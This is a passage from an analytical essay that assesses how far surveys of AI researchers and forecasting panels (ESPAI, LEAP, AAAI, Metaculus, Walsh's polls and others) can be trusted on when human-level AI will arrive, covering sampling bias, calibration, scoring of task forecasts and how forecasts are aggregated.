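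O'Donovan's team ran a survey in June and July 2024 that asked about attitudes rather than dates. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI categories on the preprint server arXiv since 2020, and invited a random 99,516 of them without offering payment. This list is much broader than ESPAI's and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organizations. The questionnaire was only in English, and more respondents worked in the United Kingdom (11%) than in China (8%), which is unlikely to match where people do AI research.

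The team also asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The team didn't define the term or give a date, so the result can't be used to confirm or correct the years forecast in ESPAI. It does suggest that belief in the eventual arrival of such AI is common, though not universal, in a wider group than ESPAI covers.

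O'Donovan and colleagues give this survey's response rate as 7.6%, while AI Impacts gives 4%. Both divide by 99,516 invitations, but they count different people as respondents.

| People counted | Number | Share of invitations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

O'Donovan's team analysed only completed surveys from people who had consented. AI Impacts compares the team's 4% response rate with ESPAI's 15%, which is slightly unfair because the 15% includes everyone who answered any question. If only completed surveys are counted, ESPAI 2023's rate is still much higher, at 14% compared with 5% for O'Donovan's team. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that some self-selection is likely in their sample.

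### Missing researchers from the leading companies

ESPAI misses some researchers because they were never invited. Portfolio reports that, according to the survey team, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The response rate doesn't reflect their absence because it covers only people who were invited. Company researchers who are invited may also answer less often, as they did in Zhang's survey.

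Including more researchers from leading AI companies would probably make the forecast date earlier. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Some worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others at universities. The academics were more skeptical that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. People who take that possibility seriously usually expect high-level machine intelligence sooner. The interviews suggest the direction of the difference, but 25 are too few to estimate its size.

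Missing these people makes the survey only slightly less accurate as a description of the whole field. Suppose they would make up 5% of a complete list and give HLMI a 90% chance by the year for which everyone else's mean estimate is 50%. Adding them would raise the mean for that year to 52%, and the mean would reach 50% one or two years earlier.

Company researchers' answers matter more to an author who cites the survey as evidence of when HLMI will arrive. That author wants the views of the best-informed people, and company researchers can see unpublished models and results. If their answers deserve half the weight instead of 5%, the mean in this example rises to 70%, and the 50% year could come a decade or more earlier.

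There are reasons not to give too much weight to the forecasts of researchers at AI companies. O'Donovan and colleagues advise skepticism toward people who assess a technology in which they have a financial stake, and many company researchers have one. Researchers who expect powerful AI within a few years also have more reason to join an AI company, so some of the difference between their forecasts and those of academics may come from who chooses to work there rather than from what they learned there.

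## Judging whether AI researchers can forecast AI

Giving extra weight to the best-informed researchers makes sense only if knowing a lot about AI helps people predict when it will reach a given level. It may help less than one would expect, because the arrival date of HLMI depends on research, but also on chip prices, how long investors keep funding AI, and what governments allow. Machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of the last three.

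ESPAI respondents seem to agree that much of this is outside their field. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if each of five inputs had separately been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms, the two inputs AI researchers know best, would have slowed it the least. However, the estimates were fairly close together, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that the team suspects some of them misunderstood the question.

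### When experts' judgment is reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting them. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick and clear feedback. Weather forecasters meet both conditions. A forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained about 70% of the time. If it did, the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply.

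Forecasts of HLMI get almost no feedback. HLMI will arrive at most once, and a researcher who gives it a 50% chance by 2047 may not learn the outcome until 2047. Even then, a single outcome can't show whether 50% was the right number. The 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. HLMI didn't arrive, but events with a 10% chance usually don't happen, so the forecasters learned very little in those nine years. Few respondents have waited even that long. In 2023, they had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the whole field, so other ways of predicting advanced AI have the same problem.

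*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports a 2016 survey, discusses whether AI experts can foresee progress in AI. It first cites Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a long study of political forecasts which found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. The paper makes a better case that AI researchers could forecast progress by extending past trends. It notes that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular over long periods, even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, and that performance in computer vision and game playing has also followed trends.

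A forecaster can get a date from a trend only by knowing which point on it corresponds to the event. This is easy when the event is solar panels falling to a given price. But nobody knows what score on any existing measure would mark the arrival of HLMI, so two researchers can accept the same trend and predict dates decades apart.

### Predictions made before the surveys

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to judge AI predictions by their history. They used a collection, commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of 257 predictions made from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever decade it was made in. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and from past predictions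 that had already failed.

The comparison with non-experts, which people still repeat, rests on a mistake. Katja Grace noticed in 2016 that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had read one column that way, but it recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of several possible answers. They accepted the correction. Their study therefore doesn't show that AI researchers predict no better than anyone else.

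The mistake doesn't affect the finding about 15 to 25 years, which gives some reason to doubt the recent surveys. The ESPAI 50% year was well outside that range in 2016, but it was 24 years away in 2023 and 18 in 2024, within the range of many earlier predictions. A correct forecast must also pass through that range at some point, so this doesn't show that the ESPAI forecast is wrong. The people in the old collection had chosen to make public predictions, and the enthusiasts among them probably had more to say. ESPAI respondents answered because someone wrote to them, so the earlier group's failures are only weak evidence about how accurate their forecasts will be.

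### Scoring the forecasts of single tasks

The surveys also contain forecasts that people can check. In 2016, the team asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. For 20 of them, the aggregate forecast was at least a 50% chance within ten years. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to.

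Levermore (2023) assessed all 32 tasks in February of that year, in an AI Impacts post. He used only the answers from the fixed-probabilities format, because the first date in the other format was still three years away. Since a laboratory might need a year to build a system for a feasible task, he compared the forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey with what AI systems had publicly done after six and a half. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be feasible, and judged that ten were.

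The table below covers eight of the tasks. The forecasts are the 50% years from the 2016 paper, which combine both formats. The verdicts are Levermore's, except for two dates of achievement, which come from two other papers. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described a program that beat leading professionals at six-player poker. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. The best human entrant had scored 90.

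| Task | 50% year in 2016 forecast | Achieved | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by February 2023 | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | Early |
| Fold laundry like a clothing-store employee | 2022 | Not by February 2023 | Late |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | 2022 | Not by February 2023 | Late |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2024 | By February 2023 | Early |
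| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | By February 2023 | Early |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2026 | By February 2023 | Early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2025 | Early |

Five tasks came earlier than forecast and three came later. The Putnam result is the largest miss by far, even allowing for DeepSeek having tested its own model on problems that had been public for about a year. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format had given 15 years for a 10% chance and 35 years for a 50% chance, and the model succeeded before even the 10% date. By the 2023 survey, respondents had shortened their estimate for a 50% chance to within ten years.

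A table like this exaggerates how much the researchers underestimated AI progress. A task forecast for 2026 or 2050 can be counted as early before that date, but it can't be counted as late until the date has passed. A fairer test uses only tasks whose forecast date has already passed. In Levermore's table, eight tasks had a median 50% year within the five and a half years he checked. Four of them had become feasible, compared with the roughly five that the researchers' probabilities implied. Of the remaining 24 tasks, six had become feasible, compared with about four expected.

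The forecasts from 2022 and 2023 are mostly too recent to score in this way. In 2023, for example, respondents gave each of three tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI by 2028: building a payment processing site from scratch, fine-tuning a language model without help, and producing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician. If AI can do one of these tasks well before 2028, that forecast was too late, but we can't tell whether any of them was too early until 2028.

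### What the score can show

Levermore summarizes the 2016 forecasts with a Brier score, a standard measure of how close probabilities came to what happened. For *N* tasks, with *p* the probability for each task and *o* equal to 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

$$B = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} (p_j - o_j)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21.

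To test whether the researchers had the pace of progress right, Levermore rescaled their forecast times. Multiplying every time by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Changes by a factor of 1.2 in either direction also made the score worse. As of early 2023, the researchers' forecasts were therefore not clearly too early or too late.

Levermore also thinks the score suggests that the researchers were good at telling which areas would advance fastest, because it worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled their forecasts among the tasks. This is weak evidence, and he shuffled only once. Someone who knew nothing about individual tasks and gave all 32 the same 28% chance would also have expected nine successes, and would have scored about 0.22, only slightly worse than the researchers. The gap is small partly because of Levermore's rounding. He counted a task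 as a 10% forecast if the year by which researchers gave it a 50% chance had not yet come, even when their real probability was probably closer to 40%. Six tasks that he counted at 10% came true, and they account for about 70% of the total error.

He acknowledges that his verdicts are also open to dispute, and gives a range of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks achieved. After publication he changed his mind about two tasks, StarCraft and a program that explains its own moves in a game, and that alone moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Because the result rests on only 32 tasks, it is modest evidence that researchers could judge the pace of AI over about six years.

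### Faster than expected in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests suggest more clearly that forecasts are too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a regular panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists and others. One question was about the time horizon, the research organization METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

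On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four fifths of the increase that experts had expected by December had appeared in under three weeks. It appeared so quickly partly because Anthropic already had the model in April, when METR's figures did not yet include it. This is only one benchmark, made up of software tasks, but people who follow the field closely had still misjudged how much its best systems could already do.

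Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

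Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so his conclusion supports his own view, though he also judges his own forecasts to have been too slow. A larger limitation is that all these forecasts cover the same 18 months. If progress was unusually fast in that period, almost everyone would have erred in the same direction, however good their methods. Several slow years could make the same people look too optimistic.

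Superforecasters, who have a proven general ability to forecast, did worse on AI than experts in the subject. This matters for the surveys because knowledge of AI seems to help people forecast it a year or two ahead, even if they have no record of good forecasting.

### From single tasks to every task

A good record on tasks like these wouldn't show that the researchers' HLMI date is accurate. The forecasts that Levermore scored ran for about six years, while the 2016 forecast for HLMI ran for 45. He looked for evidence on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones, and found none either way. Errors in the assumed pace also add up over time, so a researcher who is wrong by a factor of 1.5 misdates a task six years away by three years, but an event 45 years away by more than twenty.

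Survey teams chose the tasks because researchers could picture how AI might do them, and often because someone was already working on them. HLMI, by contrast, requires AI to do every task, including those that no AI researcher has studied, so it arrives only when AI can do the last of them.

So it matters which tasks came late. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and code, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. If robotics keeps lagging, HLMI will be late however quickly language models improve. Citing the Putnam result to argue that HLMI will come sooner than the surveys imply therefore means using a task that came early to predict when the last one will come. The Putnam result matters more for Dung's version of the arrival premise, which may require superhuman ability in only a few fields, and not physical skills such as folding a shirt.

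Respondents don't seem to derive their HLMI dates from their dates for single tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% years for the 32 tasks in both moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 of them moved later, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years. A distant date would normally move further than a near one, but a difference this large suggests that news such as the launch of ChatGPT changed people's general impression of AI more than their view of what it would be able to do next.

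### A date that keeps moving earlier

The year by which surveyed researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years. Critics of the surveys can argue that forecasters who change their minds this much didn't know much in the first place, while supporters can argue that researchers have been too cautious and are now correcting for it.

Calibration sets a limit on how forecasts may change. If a forecaster expects to give a higher probability next year, the evidence for the increase is already available, and the forecaster should raise the probability now. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities that the forecaster expects to give later:

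$$P_{\text{now}} = E\left[P_{\text{later}}\right]$$

New evidence may change a forecaster's estimate a lot, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change. Repeated changes in the same direction suggest that the forecaster is reacting too slowly to the evidence.

The rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date, but not quite to the 50% year. With no other news, the 50% year should drift later, because each year that passes without HLMI rules out the earliest possibilities. The 2016 forecast gave HLMI roughly a 9% chance of arriving by the end of 2024. Removing those years and rescaling the other 91% would put the new 50% year where the old curve reached about 54.5%, several years after 2061. Relative to that later date, researchers' forecasts have moved earlier by more than the 19 years in the headline figures.

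Even so, a change of this size would not be extraordinary for a calibrated forecaster. The 2016 forecast put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2061, and a straight line between the two puts it at roughly 30% by 2042. In 2024, the forecast chance for 2042 was 50%. Suppose that a calibrated forecaster who starts at 30% has a chance *q* of rising to 50% at some point. HLMI would arrive by 2042 in half of those cases, so the initial 30% must be at least *q*/2, which means *q* can be as high as 60%.

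The forecasts moved earlier each time, which is more suspicious than how far they moved, but four surveys allow only three comparisons. The change from 2016 to 2022 was only one or two years. If the two larger changes since then were each equally likely to go either way, both would be toward earlier dates one time in four. Those two changes may not be separate pieces of evidence, because the people who answered in 2024 were still absorbing the developments that had surprised those who answered in 2023.

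The surveys also don't follow one group of people. At least half of those who answered in 2023 had entered their area of AI in about 2018 or later, so most of them probably hadn't published at the conferences the 2016 team took its names from. Part of the change may come from newcomers who were always more optimistic. The 2016 respondents who answered again for *Forecasting AI Progress* had moved their 50% year from 2062 to 2076. Anyone extending that trend in 2019 would have expected researchers to keep giving later dates.

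The Forecasting Research Institute did follow the same people, though for less than a year and on a different question. It asked panelists how AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. A slight rise like this could mean either that forecasters react slowly to new evidence or that AI progressed more than they expected that year.

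The move from 2061 to 2042 gives some reason to suspect that researchers react too slowly, and the benchmark results of 2026 add to that suspicion. If it is right, it supports the arrival premise. Forecasters who regularly expect advances too late give too little probability to arrival by any given year, including 2100, so an author who takes their numbers at face value understates the case. The objection that forecasters have been wrong before weakens the premise only if they expected AI too soon. Predictions in the 1950s and 1960s were often too early, but the ESPAI forecasts have so far been too early mainly about robots and games.

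But a critic could reply that researchers in the later surveys may have been so impressed by chatbots that they moved their HLMI forecasts forward by more than the evidence justified. In that case, 2061 would be closer to the truth than 2042. The changes in the date can't settle this, since they would look the same whichever forecast was wrong.

### Disagreement and the average

Individual respondents disagree so much that most of them must be badly wrong. Adamczewski found that the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. Calibrated people can disagree when they have different information, but these researchers read many of the same papers, and private knowledge can hardly explain so wide a range.

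Katja Grace concedes the point in her *FAQ* for AI Impacts. She says that experts' predictions vary so widely that each expert must be fairly inaccurate on average, but adds that this "says nothing about whether as a group their aggregate judgments are good". The arithmetic supports her. For *n* respondents with probabilities *p* and a mean of *p̄*, and with *o* equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

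$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o)^2 = (\bar{p} - o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

The average error of the individuals, measured as in the Brier score, equals the error of the group's mean forecast plus the spread of opinion. If one researcher gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 90% and it happens, their errors are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. The mean forecast of 50% has an error of 0.25, and the spread makes up the other 0.16. The error of the mean forecast is therefore never larger than the average individual error, and the gap grows as the researchers disagree more.

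This doesn't make the mean good. In the example, it scores the same as answering 50% without thinking. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions but leaves those that respondents share, which a later section discusses. Grace and colleagues accept that wording effects are evidence against the aggregate as well as against individuals. Grace gives an example from 2016, when the median respondent in the fixed-years format, asked directly for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, said 10%. Among those who first considered particular occupations and then gave the chance that all of them could be automated, the median was 0.01%. Random error could not explain this thousandfold difference, and adding more respondents would not remove it.

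Researchers also seem not to know how much they disagree. In 2016, more than half thought their view of when HLMI would arrive differed "not much" from the typical researcher's. In 2023, 44% still thought so, while 46% thought they differed a moderate amount and 10% a lot. People should be less sure of their own dates when equally qualified colleagues give dates decades away, and many respondents apparently hadn't taken this into account, so their individual curves are probably too narrow. The aggregate is less affected, because averaging curves centered on different years produces a wide one.

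Averaging forecasts works better when researchers don't know what their colleagues think. People who know the usual answer tend to move toward it, which leaves the group with fewer independent judgments than its size suggests. ESPAI may be losing some of this independence, since its invitations now link to earlier results and newspapers report the headline year. A respondent who remembers reading "2047" can repeat it, or subtract a few years for recent progress.

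## Comparing the surveys with other forecasts

Forecasts from other people can help show whether ESPAI's respondents are only repeating each other. The many available forecasts put a 50% chance of advanced AI anywhere from the 2020s to the 2080s, so an author can find one to match almost any claim. A second poll is a check on the first only if people were asked roughly the same question in both. Before comparing the years, readers should therefore compare who answered, when they answered, what counted as advanced AI, and what they were asked to assume.

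### Two polls with the same definition

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* reports a survey that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, ran in January and February 2017. He surveyed 200 authors at two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing program. His results are easy to compare with Müller and Bostrom's because he used their definition of HLMI, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

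In Walsh's survey, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the robotics experts and 2039 among the readers. The median in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey was 2040. Both surveys asked for the years of a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. AI progress in the roughly four years between them should, if anything, have brought the date closer, so most of the 21-year gap between Walsh's AI experts and the earlier sample is probably due to who answered. Walsh had expected this because so many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

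The two questionnaires still differed in ways that could explain some of the gap. Walsh's respondents first judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious, as it may have done in ESPAI. They also had to choose from a list of dates that ended with "2100", "after 2100" and "never". The paper gives 2109 and 2118 as the experts' median years for a 90% chance, but the answers support only "after 2100", because respondents could not name a later year.

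Walsh's survey and ESPAI 2016 both have a 50% year of 2061, but Walsh's respondents were probably more skeptical. ESPAI's definition covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than workers, so it should have produced a later date than Walsh's. Walsh also used only fixed probabilities, the format that gives earlier dates in ESPAI.

### LEAP's 2050

The most useful recent check is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming this happens, the year they expect it.

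The median expert put the probability at 80%. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as human labor. This standard is easier to meet than ESPAI's standard for HLMI in that the AI doesn't have to do physical work or cost less than a human worker. It is harder in that a single system has to outperform nearly all professionals and be on sale. Either HLMI or LEAP's AGI could exist without the other, so forecasts for the two that differ by a few years don't necessarily reflect a difference of opinion.

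In a footnote to its post, the institute describes the standard as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is stricter than beating the 90th percentile. Quoting 2050 accurately requires checking the questionnaire for the wording that panelists saw.

The condition matters even more than the definition. The 2050 date assumes that the panel will recognize AGI this century. The overall probability of AGI by 2050 is the probability under that assumption multiplied by 80%, the chance that the assumption holds.

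| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% at about 2057, so "experts give AGI an even chance by 2050" misreports the result. (The table is approximate, because it multiplies medians from two separate answers.)

The same adjustment works in the other direction for ESPAI. The averaged curve from 2023 reaches 50% in 2047, three years before LEAP's 2050, and gives HLMI a little under 80% by 2100. If HLMI does arrive by 2100, the median date on that curve is about 2041. Under the same condition, then, LEAP's date is nine years later than ESPAI's, even though LEAP's experts answered two and a half years after ESPAI's respondents. ESPAI's instruction to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science could explain part of this gap, as could the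 time a panel would need to agree that AGI had arrived.

The mix of professions on the panel probably explains less. In its first three waves, the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on questions about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. With around 70 to 120 people in each group, the institute could still have missed modest differences. The comparison is also weak evidence about staff at the leading companies, since only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of the five the institute singled out.

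### A share that became a probability

In LEAP, panelists often predict what other panelists will say, and the institute once misreported these predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report, included a question with three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, develops new cures for cancer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The report originally stated that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

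The question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. Two readers, Yarrow Bouchard and the blogger titotal, pointed out that this percentage is different from the probability of the scenario, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

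Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect overall is

$$s = p\,a + (1 - p)\,b$$

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to say progress was rapid if it was, and 15% to say so if it wasn't. Asked what share of the panel will say progress was rapid, she should answer about 23%. A panelist who expected the panel to be unanimous and correct would give the same answer only if she thought rapid progress had a 23% chance. LEAP didn't ask panelists what share they expected in each case, so readers can't work back from the published 23% to a probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster on the panel also said he misread the question, so the average probably mixes answers to different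 questions.

It makes sense for the institute to ask about the panel, because it can poll the panelists in 2030 and score every forecast, whereas people may never agree on whether progress "was rapid". The AGI question from 2026 can be scored the same way, and it avoids the worst of the problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. That still isn't quite the probability of AGI. If panelists thought the majority had a 10% chance of being wrong either way, their 80% would correspond to an 87.5% probability that AGI itself will exist. The correction is small, and nobody knows what error rate the panelists had in mind.

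### Researchers who doubt that scaling is enough

People who think advanced AI is far off often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose annual conference is one of ESPAI's six venues. The association published the survey in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

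A researcher could consistently give both this answer and an HLMI date of 2042, although the two seem to clash, because the AAAI question doesn't ask about new methods or specify a date. Suppose she thinks that current approaches have a 20% chance of producing HLMI by 2042, and that if they don't, there is a 40% chance that somebody will find an approach that does. She would tick "unlikely" in the AAAI survey, but her overall probability of HLMI by 2042 would be 20% plus 40% of the remaining 80%, or 52%.

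The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, can make the result seem narrower than it was, because the survey question covered all current approaches, not just language models. The article reports that 67% of the respondents were academics and 53% came from North America. In other surveys, academics and people who had studied in North America tended to be more skeptical, so a sample with more company researchers or more people from Asia might have given a figure below 76%.

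The survey counts against Dung's argument from scale, because most of its respondents thought a similar claim unlikely. It doesn't affect his point that 2100 leaves time for new methods. ESPAI's dates aren't evidence that researchers endorse the argument from scale.

An older poll of the association's Fellows, its most distinguished members, shows how broad answer options can hide differences between forecasts. In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked them when "superintelligence" would arrive, and 80 replied. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". The "more than 25 years" option began in 2041 and covered forecasts of both 2045 and 2500, so these results don't necessarily show near-unanimous skepticism.

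### Fifty-nine people at a summit

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and in work on other threats to humanity's survival, polled attendees. Fifty-nine of them let the organizers publish their answers. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045.

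The organizers defined AGI as one or more AI systems that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They copied much of the wording of ESPAI's question on full automation of labor (FAOL), including "Think feasibility, not adoption". In December 2024, ESPAI's respondents put FAOL at 2098, 65 years later than the summit's date. Replacing "all" with "more than 90%" removes the hardest occupations and might account for many of those years. This difference in wording can't explain why the summit's date is also 17 years earlier than LEAP's, since LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. One summit attendee said leaving out physical work would bring their dates forward by one to three years.

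Selection is a much better explanation. People who expect AGI in 2080 have less reason to make AI safety their career, and the organizers invited people because of that career. Even if four in five AI researchers had a 50% year of 2045 or earlier, which is more than the surveys suggest, the chance that 59 picked at random would all have one that early is about two in a million. The poll is good evidence of what leading people in this community expect, but almost no evidence of what AI researchers in general expect. Adding it to a list of "expert surveys" would give the earliest dates too much weight.

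### Metaculus from month to month

Metaculus lets anyone submit forecasts and change them at any time. In late October 2026, its median forecast for the "first general AI system" was 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. About 1,900 people had given forecasts. The median for a "weakly general" system was 3 September 2027.

The full question describes a set of tests. A copy on Manifold, another forecasting site, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, requires a single system that can pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose it as a machine. Longterm Wiki lists the other requirements as robotic abilities and high scores on two benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions) and APPS (programming problems). It cautions that a system could pass every test and still be unable to replace a human worker.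 The same forecasters would therefore probably give an earlier date for this question than for HLMI.

The Metaculus forecast also moves quickly. In February 2025, the median date for the first general system was April 2030 (*When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, 2020). By October 2025 it was June 2033, and a year later it was back in 2030. Hundreds of people joined over that period, so some of the movement may reflect who was forecasting. A citation to the forecast therefore needs the day as well as the year.

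Some of the forecasts are probably out of date. The forecast for the weakly general system gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 23 September 2026, but that date had already passed and the question was still open. Some forecasters may believe that a system already qualifies, and others have presumably not looked at their forecasts for months.

### The polls side by side

| Poll | When | Who answered | What has to exist | Assumption or condition | 50% date |
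| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAI | December 2024 | 1,580 authors at AI venues | Machines better and cheaper at every task | No major disruption to science | 2042 |
| LEAP, experts | April–May 2026 | AI scientists, economists, industry and policy experts | AGI for non-physical work, recognized by most panelists | Happens before 2100 | 2050 (about 2057 without the condition) |
| LEAP, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | People with strong forecasting records | Same | Same | 2047 |
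| AAAI | Published March 2025 | 475 people, mostly academics | AGI from scaling current approaches | – | None (76% say unlikely) |
| Summit | February 2026 | 59 people working on existential risk | AI able to automate over 90% of roles | None reported | 2033 |
| Walsh, AI experts | January–February 2017 | 200 authors at AI conferences | Machine as good as a typical human in most professions | None reported | 2061 |
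| Walsh, robotics experts | January–February 2017 | 101 robotics researchers | Same | None reported | 2065 |
| Walsh, non-experts | January–February 2017 | 548 readers of a news article | Same | None reported | 2039 |
| Metaculus, general AI | October 2026 | About 1,900 users | One system that passes a set of tests | None reported | November 2030 |

Each organization in the table asked a different question, so averaging the last column would not produce a meaningful forecast. The individual rows are more useful for testing specific concerns about ESPAI. LEAP's forecasts from economists and superforecasters help test whether only people who build AI expect advanced AI this century. The AAAI row helps test whether researchers' dates simply assume that today's methods will keep working.

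### What agreement adds

Suppose that several polls did agree on a date. How much this should raise a reader's confidence depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Each poll has errors of its own, which come from its wording, its sample or its answer format. All of them may also share an error, for example if everyone is extending the same trend and the trend is about to break. If the shared error is typically *c* years and each poll's own error is typically *u* years, the typical error of the average of *n* polls is

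$$\sqrt{c^2 + \frac{u^2}{n}}$$

In an invented example where polls share an error of 15 years and each has an individual error of 10, one poll is typically off by 18 years and the average of six by about 15.5. Even averaging a thousand polls would not bring the error below 15. If the whole 18 years were individual error, averaging six polls would cut it to about seven. When surveys share much of their error, a long list of them can be barely more informative than a single good one.

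The forecasters in these polls saw the same launches and read the same benchmark results. They can also see other groups' forecasts, because Metaculus displays its median to everyone and LEAP publishes its results after each wave. Some of the most cited AI scientists on LEAP's panel have presumably received ESPAI's invitation too, so a few people may be counted twice. Todd found underestimates among superforecasters, AI experts and the public alike, as a shared error would produce.

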